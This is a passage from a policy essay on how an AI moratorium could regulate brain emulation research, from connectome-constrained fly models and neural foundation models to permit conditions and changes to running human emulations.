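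In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in general, using an artificial "teacher" network to represent a brain and a "student" network with the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties. They found that a connectome often doesn't determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task. However, training the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can make its remaining neurons match too, according to the abstract of a talk by Beiran posted by World Wide (2024). The theory can also rank neurons by how useful they would be to record.

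Wiring is also more informative when connections are sparse or their strengths are roughly known. In a separate test, Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The typical correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. With rough estimates of connection strengths as well, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. This is encouraging for connectomics, since brains are sparsely connected and synapse counts give some idea of strength, but the digit networks lacked the feedback loops that are common in brains.

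Without a connectome, the task determines even less about how a network works. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task with the same error measure solved it through different internal mechanisms.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Some newer work tries to make fly models more faithful. *ApproxBrain* (2026) cites an August 2026 study that used connectome-constrained modelling to identify the neurons and synapses that sustain a fly's spontaneous activity. The 2024 whole-brain model lacks this activity. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) combines the brain with the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and uses no training.

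Other researchers use the wiring as a design for artificial networks. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) applies it to tasks that no fly has faced, and cites FLYNN, a robot-navigation network based on the layout of a fly's brain. *FlyCNS* (2026) uses fly wiring to organise information for controlling a body when communication is limited.

Similar work has begun with mammals. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks whose starting weights reflect the measured wiring of mouse visual cortex. These networks do better on decision tasks than networks without that wiring. Because training can change the starting weights, they constrain the model much less than fixed weights would.

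### Recovering a brain or performing a task

The training target alone doesn't separate these two kinds of work. The motion study trained its model on a task in order to recover unmeasured properties of real cells. The researchers also trained five ordinary convolutional networks, each with 414,666 fitted values, to estimate how low the task error could go. A team that only wanted a motion detector could have used one of those networks and not built the brain-wiring model.

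How the team chooses between a better task score and a closer match to the animal matters more. Suppose the models in which T4c cells prefer downward motion had scored slightly better than those in which they prefer upward motion. A team trying to recover the fly's brain would still reject the downward models, because recordings show that the real cells prefer upward motion, while a team building a motion detector would keep them. The first team would also leave the measured wiring alone even if changing it improved the score.

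An inspector could check this without asking about motives. The training code shows whether the measured values stayed fixed, and the project's records show whether the team chose versions by how well they matched the animal. By this standard, all three 2024 studies were trying to recover something about a fly, though Cowley and colleagues recovered the roles of cell types rather than a circuit. None of the three models learns after its values are set, so none contains the fly's own learning rule, which would probably interest AI developers more than a motion detector would.

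### Four possible rules

A moratorium could turn this distinction into a rule in several ways. Applied to the studies as published, four candidates give these results:

| | Lappalainen and colleagues | Shiu and colleagues | Cowley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit only to recordings | Forbids | Permits | Forbids, unless recordings of behaviour count |
| Fit at most 1,000 values | Permits, unless the decoder counts | Permits | Forbids |
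| Include a shuffled-wiring control | Forbids until the team adds one | Permits | Forbids, as there is no wiring to shuffle |
| No training on tasks the animal doesn't perform | Depends on the definition of the task | Permits | Permits |

Fitting only to recordings has the best theoretical support, because recordings from a few neurons can determine values that training on a task leaves undetermined. But requiring it would have ruled out the motion study, which made accurate predictions about dozens of cell types without using any recordings in training. Fitting to recordings also doesn't guarantee a faithful model. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted networks to recordings from mice and found that some biological features, such as structured connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved predictions of how a circuit responds when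 researchers disturb it with light.

A cap on fitted values is easy to check, but it would penalise models of larger regions. If a region had ten times as many cell types as the motion model and the same share of pairs connected, its model would need about 60,000 connection strengths instead of 604. The cap would also miss the most worrying case, a learning rule, which might have only a handful of adjustable values.

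A shuffled-wiring control takes little effort, and fly modellers have used one before. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* compared a model of 20,089 neurons with a randomised version. How much the control shows depends on the shuffle, however. Shiu and colleagues kept the overall distribution of weights but otherwise scattered them at random, which real wiring can outperform more easily than a shuffle that preserves each neuron's number of connections. The rule must also specify that the two versions be compared on how well they predict the animal, because real cortical wiring outperforming shuffled wiring on a decision task is evidence that the wiring is useful for AI.

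The rule against tasks the animal doesn't perform would cover the fly network trained on human-designed tasks, and probably FLYNN. The motion study is borderline, because flies detect motion but don't estimate optic flow in animated films. An agency would have to judge the study by the circuit's function, not by the images used or the form of the output. The rule would be useless for a human emulation, since people perform nearly every task an AI developer might want a system to do.

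For animal models, I would allow training on a task that the modelled circuit performs, provided the measured wiring and signs stay fixed and the team tests the result against recordings or interventions withheld from training. The team should run the same test on the shuffled control. This rule would permit Shiu and colleagues' model as it stands, and the motion study once its team added a control. Cowley and colleagues' network contains no copied wiring, so the agency could treat it as an ordinary small neural network. For human emulations, the agency should allow fitting only to recordings of brain activity.

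## Large models trained on recordings of brain activity

To build a foundation model of neural activity, researchers train one large network to predict recordings from many brains, then adapt it to a new animal or person with a little extra data. This doesn't require a connectome. Training sets all of the network's parameters, whereas a connectome-constrained network keeps the measured wiring fixed.

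### A shared model of mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the animals watched videos. They trained the shared part of their model on eight of the mice, using about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of recordings.

One part of the model uses the mouse's eye movements to work out what reached its retina, and another turns running speed and pupil size into a measure of how alert the animal is. The results go into the core, a large network that keeps track of earlier frames and describes each point in the image with 512 numbers. Finally, a readout predicts the activity of each neuron as

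*r* = exp(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the core's description of the spot in the image that the neuron responds to. The 512 weights in *w* and the baseline *b* belong to that neuron alone. Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise the sum of

*r* − *y* · log *r*

over every neuron and moment, where *y* is the recorded activity. Each term is smallest when *r* equals *y*.

To adapt the model to a new mouse, the team froze the shared core and trained only the other parts. They scored the predictions for each neuron by dividing their correlation with the recorded responses by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allowed, so a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, the median score across neurons was above 0.65 in all four new mice after less than 30 minutes of training data. Models trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than an hour of data to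 reach that score.

The model had trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to still images, drifting stripes, flashing dots, noise patterns and fields of moving dots. For drifting stripes, 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse were enough for a score above 0.55. Without the shared core, reaching that score again took more than an hour of video data.

The weights in *w* contain some information about anatomy. A simple classifier used them to predict which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 percent accuracy (guessing would give 25 percent) and which of 11 cell types it was with 32 percent accuracy (guessing would give 9 percent). Other studies have used the same weights to help predict which neurons connect.

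*ZAPBench* (2025) is a public benchmark for predicting activity across the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. The larvae are transparent enough for researchers to watch their neurons under a light microscope.

### Larger datasets and human recordings

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva et al., 2026) scaled up the mouse work to 2.3 million neurons from 73 animals. The model can predict neural activity from video, forecast it from earlier activity, or estimate the animal's behaviour. It kept improving with more data, but adding parameters beyond a moderate size helped little. Language models have usually had enough data to benefit from more parameters, so there is no obvious lesson here for AI developers.

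Human recordings are much coarser. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag the activity of large groups of neurons by several seconds. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, the largest fMRI model described here, built by a team at Meta. Existing AI models, including the language model Llama 3, convert a film's pictures, sound and words into numerical features. A transformer then learns to predict brain scans from those features. The team used 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people, but the main training set came from only 25. They used the others mostly to test how well the model generalised.

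In the cleanest dataset, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with a group's average response, about twice that of the median individual's scan. Individual scans are a weak benchmark, though, because they are noisy and people differ. Predicting one person's responses is more relevant to emulation. After fine-tuning on up to an hour of a person's scans, the model predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a simple linear model trained only on the same person's scans.

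EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is cheaper, so its datasets are larger. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that REVE, a 2025 model, was trained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models with up to 1.97 billion parameters and a collection of 79,910 hours. In one comparison, though, models did better with fewer hours from a wider range of sources, and fitted curves suggested that performance would peak near 22,000 hours for one size of model and 40,000 for a larger one.

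Two benchmarks offer more support for scaling. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models pretrained on more datasets and models with more parameters tended to rank higher across 58 test datasets. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20,000 evaluations for *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* and concluded that expanding the training data was promising. All three results could be right if the variety of the recordings matters more than their length.

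### Predicting an intervention

An emulation has to match a brain's internal causal dynamics, including what happens after an intervention. Wang and colleagues' model doesn't, because its readout formula predicts each neuron's activity from the video, the mouse's behaviour and that neuron's own weights, but not from the activity of any other neuron. If someone silenced a thousand of the model's neurons by setting their *r* to zero, its predictions for all the others would stay the same, whereas in a real cortex the activity of many other neurons would change.

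Willeke and colleagues' model can use the activity of some neurons to predict the activity of others, so an experimenter could simulate silencing cells by entering zeros for their activity. But the model has learned only which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed brain. Suppose two neurons receive input from a third but are not connected to each other. They usually fire together, so the model would probably predict, wrongly, that silencing one quiets the other.

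More passive recordings wouldn't necessarily solve this. García Alanis and colleagues explain the problem with a simple system whose state *x* changes as

d*x*/d*t* = −(*a x*³ − *c x* − *d*) + *b u* + noise,

where *u* is the strength of some stimulation and *b* is how strongly the system responds to it. Without stimulation, *u* is zero and *b* disappears from the equation, so no recording, however long, can reveal its value.

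Suppose *a* and *c* are 1 and *d* is 0. The system then has two resting states, at −1 and +1, and without noise, moving it from the first to the second takes a push (*b u*) of about 0.385. If *b* is 1 in one patient and 3 in another, stimulation (*u*) of 0.2 gives pushes of 0.2 and 0.6. Only the second patient's brain changes state, although the two patients' resting recordings look the same.

The team trained one network on undisturbed versions of 60 such systems and another on versions with stimulation, then adapted both to 20 new systems. With only two to five measurements from each new system, the second network predicted responses to stimulation better than the first. The whole experiment was simulated, and the networks received exact values that no brain scanner could supply. The experiment shows that the problem exists but not how badly it affects real brain models.

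Showing a new video is also an intervention, because it changes the brain's input, and Wang and colleagues' model predicts its effects well. The training recordings included responses to many videos, but none were made while neurons were silenced or artificially stimulated. Neither Wang and colleagues nor d'Ascoli and colleagues tested that kind of intervention, and García Alanis and colleagues say that most evaluations of human brain models leave it out. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that, even for ordinary stimuli, the original evaluation of TRIBE v2 omitted several basic features of sensory cortex, including the map of the visual field.

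A network fitted to recordings could still pass such a test if it modelled connections between neurons. In the optogenetic study in the previous section, adding biological structure to such networks improved their predictions of how a circuit responds to disturbance. Without that structure, a foundation model is better described as a simulation of brain responses than as an emulation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly treats TRIBE v2 and Wang and colleagues' model as complements to models of receptors and circuits, not replacements.

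### Low-fidelity uploads

Some people hope to copy an individual without first mapping the brain's wiring. Gwern's *WBE and DRL* proposes training a network to imitate a brain using data about it, as a middle way between emulating every neuron and training an AI from scratch. Mitelut's *lo fi approaches for uploading* proposes combining recordings of neurons with detailed records of behaviour.

The most concrete plan, described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), is a proposed $10 million project to film a mouse and record its sounds throughout its life, then train an artificial network to be its virtual twin. Researchers would first have to compare the network with the two-year-old mouse on new tasks. They would then use a connectome scan to check that the two were functionally equivalent.

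A model of a particular person might be trained on years of their speech, writing and other behaviour, and on any brain recordings they could tolerate. It would be a more elaborate version of the language model trained on a diary, and its output would still be a guess on anything the person had never mentioned or thought about in a scanner. TRIBE v2 represents the surface of the cortex as 20,484 points and predicts one value per second for each. Each point stands for about 800,000 of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. That resolution probably loses most of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

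The model would also be unreliable for changes its training data didn't cover. If nobody had recorded the person drunk, the model could describe how people in general behave after four drinks, but it would not represent how alcohol affects this person's receptors.

A low-fidelity upload is the hardest case for an exemption because its builders want an emulation but use the methods of an AI company. It would fail the tests of origin and structure, since it has no scan or copied wiring, and its share of measured parameters would be zero. A successful one would also exceed any limit on general capability. It could do better on the match test because, unlike with a destructive scan, the original person is still alive, so an agency could ask both the person and the upload new questions for years.

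Even good answers wouldn't prove much if the developer had started from a large language model. Such a model has already learned a great deal about how people talk, so a few thousand pages of someone's messages might be enough for it to imitate them convincingly. An AI company could fine-tune its best model on one volunteer's messages, add some brain scans and apply for an emulation permit.

The agency could test whether the brain recordings matter by retraining the model with them shuffled in time, so that they no longer matched what the person was seeing or doing. If the shuffled version predicted the person's new choices equally well, the recordings would have contributed nothing, and the agency should treat the project as ordinary AI. The agency could also repeat the training with another person's recordings. Passing these checks would show only that the brain data helped, and the model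 could still lack most of the original brain's internal dynamics.

### Using brain data to improve AI

Brain recordings could also help AI developers directly. In brain-tuning, researchers adjust a speech or language model so that its internal activity better predicts the brain activity of people who hear or read the same words. They hope this improves the model's handling of meaning.

The measured gains from training on brain recordings are small or mixed so far. *BrainWavLM* (2025) reports that tuning a speech model on brain recordings improved its predictions of brain activity by 12.5 percent. Tuning the same model on the internal features of LLaMA, a language model, improved them by 11.1 percent. Even for predicting brain activity, nearly all the benefit was available without training on brain recordings.

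Other studies measured language skills. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) found that speech models did better on tasks involving meaning after tuning on several people's brain scans. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), brain-tuned models beat a control in every setting tested, but the original model, before brain-tuning, still did better in some. The comparison with the original model would matter most to an AI developer, who would otherwise use that model.

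Brain data is also scarce. Meta's team assembled 1,118 hours of scans, whereas developers train large language models on trillions of words. Brain-tuning would become more important if a model could learn something from a small amount of brain data that it couldn't learn from text, but these studies don't show that.

Developers could instead borrow the designs of brain models, though so far brain models have mostly borrowed from AI. Wang and colleagues built the core of their model from convolutional and memory networks that AI researchers had already developed. Adding attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers, made little difference when data was plentiful and worsened results when it was scarce. Willeke and colleagues used a vision transformer and a method from language models for representing time. Neither team reports using its design to improve a general AI system.

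### Training computation and permit conditions

Training the brain models themselves takes little computation by the standards of a moratorium. These estimates assume six operations per parameter per token, except in the first row, which assumes a generous 10¹¹ operations per video frame, tripled to account for backpropagation.

| Training run | Assumed data | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' shared model | 36 million video frames, counting repeats | 10¹⁹ |
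| A 1.97-billion-parameter EEG model | 79,910 hours, 20 electrodes, one token per electrode per second | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| A 1-billion-parameter mouse model | Willeke and colleagues' 150 billion tokens, once | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| A 3-billion-parameter language model used for features | 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²³ |

Only the language model would exceed the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. The same is true of low-fidelity uploads. A person who speaks 20,000 tokens a day produces about 73 million tokens in ten years. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter language model on all of them once would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too little to require reporting. A compute threshold would therefore miss an upload built on an existing model, so an agency would need permit conditions that cover more than the size of the training run.

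A cap on the number of parameters would do little harm to this research. Making the mouse models larger brings little benefit with present data, and a limit of a few billion parameters would allow even the largest EEG model above. A cap on hours of recording would be harder to justify, since the mouse models need more data. Restricting the kind of data would be better. An agency could allow recordings, stimuli and simple behaviour such as running speed, but require separate approval for using large collections of text or starting weights from a general AI model. TRIBE v2 could still qualify if the permit listed the AI models it takes features from and required the laboratory to keep them frozen, as Meta's team did.

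The permit could also limit outputs, because a model that produces speech or chooses actions is much easier to turn into an assistant than one that predicts the activity of visual neurons. The permit should cover how people use the predictions too. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) uses TRIBE v2 to generate artificial brain scans as training data for another model. If a permit restricted only real recordings, a company could use artificial ones for brain-tuning.

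Reuse of weights is the hardest of these to control. A shared core is useful because a laboratory can freeze it and attach new parts, but a robotics company could do the same to control a machine. An agency could require approval before anyone adapted a core to a task unrelated to neuroscience, but this would work only while the laboratory controlled the weights, and Meta has already published the weights of TRIBE v2.

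## Worm, fly and mouse emulations

In its first years, an exemption for emulation would mostly cover models of small animals. None of these models yet qualifies as a whole brain emulation. Most of the figures below come from *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* by Schons.

| | Worm (*C. elegans*) | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | About 140,000 in the brain | About 70 million |
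| Connectome | Complete | Complete, including the nerve cord | About 1/500 of the brain |
| Leading model | Whole nervous system with a body | Whole brain with a body | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Hardware for a whole-brain model | Laptop | Laptop | GPU cluster |
| Neurons recorded individually | About 50% | About 1% | About 2% |
| Main failings | Few behaviours, often inaccurate; no learning | Movement comes from separate controllers; almost no learning | No whole-brain model |

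### The worm

OpenWorm, a 2010s project, combined the worm's wiring with models of its ion channels and the mechanics of its body. BAAIWorm, a newer model from China, also lets the simulated worm's movements change what its sensory neurons receive. According to Schons, the models reproduce few behaviours, often inaccurately. BAAIWorm's synapses are fixed, so it can't learn as a live worm does, for example by associating a smell with an experience.

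Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no convincing digital worm, because they lack the measurements that the diagram leaves out. A laptop has enough computing power. A model neuron and its synapses usually need 1–10 million operations a second, so the whole worm needs at most about 3 × 10⁹. The lack of a digital worm suggests that larger animals will also be hard to emulate, but it is only weak evidence because the worm projects had little money.

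### The fly and the claim of an upload

In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The map includes the nerve cord, which turns signals from the brain into coordinated leg movements.

The best-known fly model has no nerve cord. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom and then ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The company had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had built.

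The brain model and the body model exchange signals in a loop. When virtual dust settles on the fly's antennae, the software activates the matching touch neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The software reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers in the body model turn each command into joint movements, and a physics program works out where the body goes over the next 15 milliseconds. The new position changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

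Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly a few descending neurons affect movements such as turning, although a fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons. The controllers had already learned to imitate real flies' movements. Eon also connected Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but calls the model's activity "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects the fly's behaviour.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and made the body groom when it was dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and privately advises Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

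Andregg replied that there are different levels of upload. The newsletter responded that, by that standard, Shiu and colleagues' model would already have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. The critics are right that the video is poor evidence for the brain model. The earlier experiments on live flies, which tested the brain model without a body, are better evidence.

### How a trained controller can do the brain's work

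In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading realistic movement can be by attaching a worm's brain to a fly's body. They fed signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, and kept the worm's wiring fixed. A separate artificial network, the decoder, read the worm's motor neurons and controlled 42 simulated motors in the fly's legs.

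The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a score for each and adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score depended on how closely the leg movements matched those of real flies. Although worms have no legs, the combined animal learned to walk realistically.

Part of the explanation is that sensors on the body send the legs' positions into the worm network, so its activity rises and falls with each step. The decoder therefore receives the leg positions in scrambled form and only has to learn how to push the legs next.

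Brunton and colleagues think a random network would have worked equally well, but they didn't try one. One reviewer asked them to test this with a random network and a shuffled connectome. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have helped. A third asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had started with a fly's brain and connected its senses properly.

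### The control experiment

A team can test whether the real wiring matters by attaching several "brains" to the same body: the real connectome, a rewired (shuffled) copy, a random network, and a simple script. If the controllers were already finished, as Eon's were, the team can swap the brains without further training. If the team trained a decoder to read the real connectome, it must train a new one for each replacement, for just as long. Otherwise the replacements would fail because the decoder had adapted to different signals, and the real wiring would look essential even if it wasn't.

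In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran most of this experiment. They kept the fly's wiring fixed and trained the parts around it, along with some values for each neuron, first by imitating an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. They did the same with three other networks.

| Average angle error, in degrees | Slow, straight walking | Sharpest turn |
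|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Conventional network | 6.8 | 13.9 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 125.4 |

The real wiring helped, but the conventional network also controlled the body fairly well, so walking alone is not evidence of a working fly brain. The better score doesn't show that the model is faithful either. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, the same assumption that made Shiu and colleagues' model wrong about bitter tastes. The trained parts may have compensated for many connections with the wrong sign. For a moratorium, the result is mainly evidence that a connectome can be a useful design for a robot controller.

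A stricter experiment leaves out training altogether. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies with connection strengths fixed at the synapse counts. They stimulated two descending neurons that make a real fly walk forward, and read the output directly from the motor neurons. Their main measure was whether opposing muscles took turns:

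*S* = average of −ρ(*e*, *f*).

Here *e* and *f* are the activity of the motor neurons that extend and flex a joint, and ρ is the correlation between them. *S* is positive when the two groups alternate and negative when they are active together. Pairs with too little activity count as zero.

The team compared each fly's network with at least 30 rewired versions. Many of these were more rhythmic than the real network, so rhythm alone would not have set the real wiring apart. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17 for coordination, while the best rewired versions scored about 0.15 and 0.08. The team ran each network at whichever of 132 settings gave it the best coordination score, so the choice of settings did not favor the real wiring.

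When the researchers then swapped inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, coordination disappeared, although the neurons stayed active. Swapping inputs within each group preserved 81–96 percent of the coordination. This preprint is good evidence that the wiring itself coordinates the muscles in the model, but the scores are far below the maximum of 1 and the simulation had no body. An agency would also want a comparison with recordings from walking flies.

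### The mouse

The cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). It took more than 150 scientists over seven years (NIH, *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*). CONNECTS, the American programme that followed, will take many years, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

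The models are also partial. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, cited a model of 230,000 neurons from the visual cortex, about 0.3 percent of the brain. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of a rat's brain, but had to assume much of the wiring. According to Schons, nobody had connected a rodent brain model to a simulated body as of October 2025. He thinks that recording every neuron in a mouse may not happen until late this century, if ever, so even a model with perfect wiring would be hard to check.

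Eon nevertheless planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. When the cubic-millimetre map appeared in 2025, Forrest Collman, one of the researchers, said that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible but that he hoped it would be in three or four years, KION reported. If he is right, Eon will reach its deadline before a whole-brain map exists and would have to guess most of the wiring.

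### Where a law could draw the line

Suppose one laboratory models 10,000 fly neurons and discovers a learning rule far more efficient than backpropagation, while another runs an emulation of a complete mouse brain in which the synapses never change. The fly research would probably interest AI developers more, but most simple limits would restrict only the mouse emulation.

| Limit | Small model with a powerful learning rule | Mouse model that can't learn |
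|---|---|---|
| Insects and worms only | Permits | Forbids |
| At most 1 million neurons | Permits | Forbids |
| Simple behaviour only | Permits, until someone trains it further | Depends on the body attached |
| No learning | Forbids | Permits |
| Compute | Permits | Permits, unless the model neurons are very detailed |

A species limit is easy to understand, and inspectors could check it against tissue records. But it is unclear how the limit would apply to Brunton and colleagues' model, which has the brain of one species and the body of another, and it would not stop a laboratory from joining many copies of a permitted brain. It would also treat a larval zebrafish, a vertebrate, differently from a fly, although each has roughly 100,000 neurons.

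Counting neurons detects the joined copies but ignores what each neuron does. Each neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model has little more than a voltage, while each one in Jin and colleagues' model has a state of 32 numbers. A count would treat these neurons as equal. It would also give the Blue Brain rat model a score about thirty times the fly model's, though of the two only the fly model can select behaviours.

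Behavioural tests have the opposite problem, because a body with good controllers makes almost any brain model look capable. If the laboratory removed the body, the same model would show no behaviour and pass the test.

A ban on learning would stop researchers from properly emulating even a worm, and it would need to define learning carefully. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second during normal activity, which poses little danger. But Jin and colleagues' network had fixed wiring and no learning rule of its own, and an outside program still trained it to walk and fly. A useful rule would cover both outside training and lasting changes that the model makes to itself.

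Compute limits would not catch emulations of small animals. A fly model needs at most about 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second, less than a ten-thousandth of what the MIRI draft agreement would allow in an undeclared cluster. If the model learned continuously for a year and every operation counted as training, the total would be about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP.

### Whether to exempt small animals outright

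One of the better reasons for an exemption is that a ban would be hard to enforce. Researchers can run worm and fly models on a laptop, and the code for several is already public. Inspectors would have to search ordinary computers to find violations, a very intrusive measure for models that can do so little. An outright exemption would let inspectors concentrate on large clusters.

The medical case is weaker for insects than for mammals. The Allen Institute hopes that a human brain emulation will help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and test drugs. Flies could still contribute to medicine. Greg Jefferis, a senior author of the male fly map, says that learning how genes affect wiring should eventually help explain conditions such as autism and schizophrenia.

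The main argument against an exemption is that methods developed on small brains carry over to larger ones. Innovate UK expects the techniques behind the fly map to help with larger brains, and Eon describes a progression from fly to mouse to human. Small brains may also contain useful algorithms. Schons proposes searching them for efficient ways to process information, and says AI and robotics are among the fields that could benefit. A government that had halted AI development would see some of those benefits as risks.

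A reasonable compromise would exempt worm, fly and larval zebrafish models from prior approval, provided no part of them learns after the laboratory fits them. A laboratory could add a learning rule from the scientific literature if it notified the agency. It would need approval to search for a new rule or to train the model for tasks unrelated to the animal. Inspectors would still miss some violations on private laptops, but researchers at universities and companies would know what the law required.

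### What a staged permit would require

For larger animals, the agency could require evidence from one species before it allowed a whole-brain model of the next. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, has called for agreed definitions, success criteria and ways of validating claims. The agency could require permit holders to use them.

Before testing its fly model and moving on to mice, a laboratory would state which behaviours and circuits the model should reproduce, in what detail and with how much error. Guan and colleagues did this. In one exchange experiment, the second fly's coordination collapsed as predicted, but only 69–77 percent of its active motor neurons stayed active, and the team had required 80 percent. They reported the test as failed, though without a standard fixed in advance a laboratory could easily have called it a success.

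The model would then have to pass the match test on live flies and do better than its shuffled controls. If it used a trained controller, the behavioural tests would be repeated with the substitute brains described above. The agency would need the complete code to rerun everything. The Decoder reported that when Eon announced its fly, the code for the brain was public but the new code connecting the brain to the body was not.

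The agency would also have to judge how the next stage might help AI developers. The laboratory would disclose any learning rule it had found and compare it with ordinary training methods on small problems. If the rule needed far fewer examples than those methods, the agency could withhold the next permit even if the fly model had passed every biological test. Researchers could emulate the mouse brain in steps, starting with a region with fixed synapses, then the same region with learning, and only then the whole brain.

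Requiring a complete emulation of each animal before work on the next can begin would probably be too strict. Fly research might still be on hold for lack of a convincing worm emulation. The Allen Institute estimates that full fly and zebrafish emulations are three to eight years away, so work on whole-brain mouse models couldn't begin until about 2029 to 2034. Requiring researchers to pass tests only on selected circuits would let them move on sooner, but would give less assurance that their methods work in the rest of the brain.

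The permit would also need to cover the release of a complete mouse map, even if imaging and tracing could begin earlier. Schons thinks a simple mouse model would need about 20 GPUs, which is close to the number that the MIRI draft agreement would leave undeclared. Once the map was public, the agency would therefore have little chance of finding everyone who used it.

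## Changing a human emulation while it runs

No human emulation exists, so how much anyone may change one is a question of principle. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) write that a detailed emulation may be decades away, if it is feasible at all. They give a reason to consider the question early: useful emulations are not imminent, so people have no incentive yet to discount the emulations' interests.

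An agency could approve a fly model with fixed synapses once and then check that nobody had altered it. That wouldn't work for a human emulation that can form memories of events, because those memories would change it from the approved version within minutes of starting.

### Six kinds of change

Under both draft treaties, training includes any process that optimises an AI's parameters by a search or learning method. Read literally, this wording treats six kinds of change to a running emulation very differently.

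| Change | Example | Is it training? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | The emulation remembers a conversation | Probably |
| Correcting a fault or treating an illness | A technician stops seizures that began with a scanning error | Only if the technician finds the correction by search or fitting |
| Editing for a trait | An engineer makes the emulation less easily bored | Only if the engineer finds the edit by search or fitting |
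| Searching over altered copies | A laboratory tries 1,000 edits and keeps the best result | Yes |
| Joining it to trained AI components | A laboratory connects a language model to its speech areas | Connecting them is not, but adjusting the connection to work better is |
| Running it faster or in many copies | Ten copies run at ten times natural speed | No |

An engineer who removed an emulation's fear by manually changing its parameters would not be training it, but ordinary learning, such as the emulation learning someone's name, would probably count as training. A lawyer could argue that a brain stores a name without optimising anything, but this is harder to argue for skills, which people improve by trying things and repeating what works.

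The agency needs a rule for when an AI component counts as part of an emulation. An emulated person who types questions to a language model is using a tool, as anyone might. But if the model exchanges signals directly with their neurons, it may be doing part of their thinking, and the agency should treat it as part of the emulation.

Speeding up or copying an emulation changes no parameters, so a limit on parameter changes would not cover either one, and they need a separate limit. A hundred copies running at a hundred times natural speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year. That could matter more to AI development than a small edit to one copy.

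### Excluding memory but not optimisation

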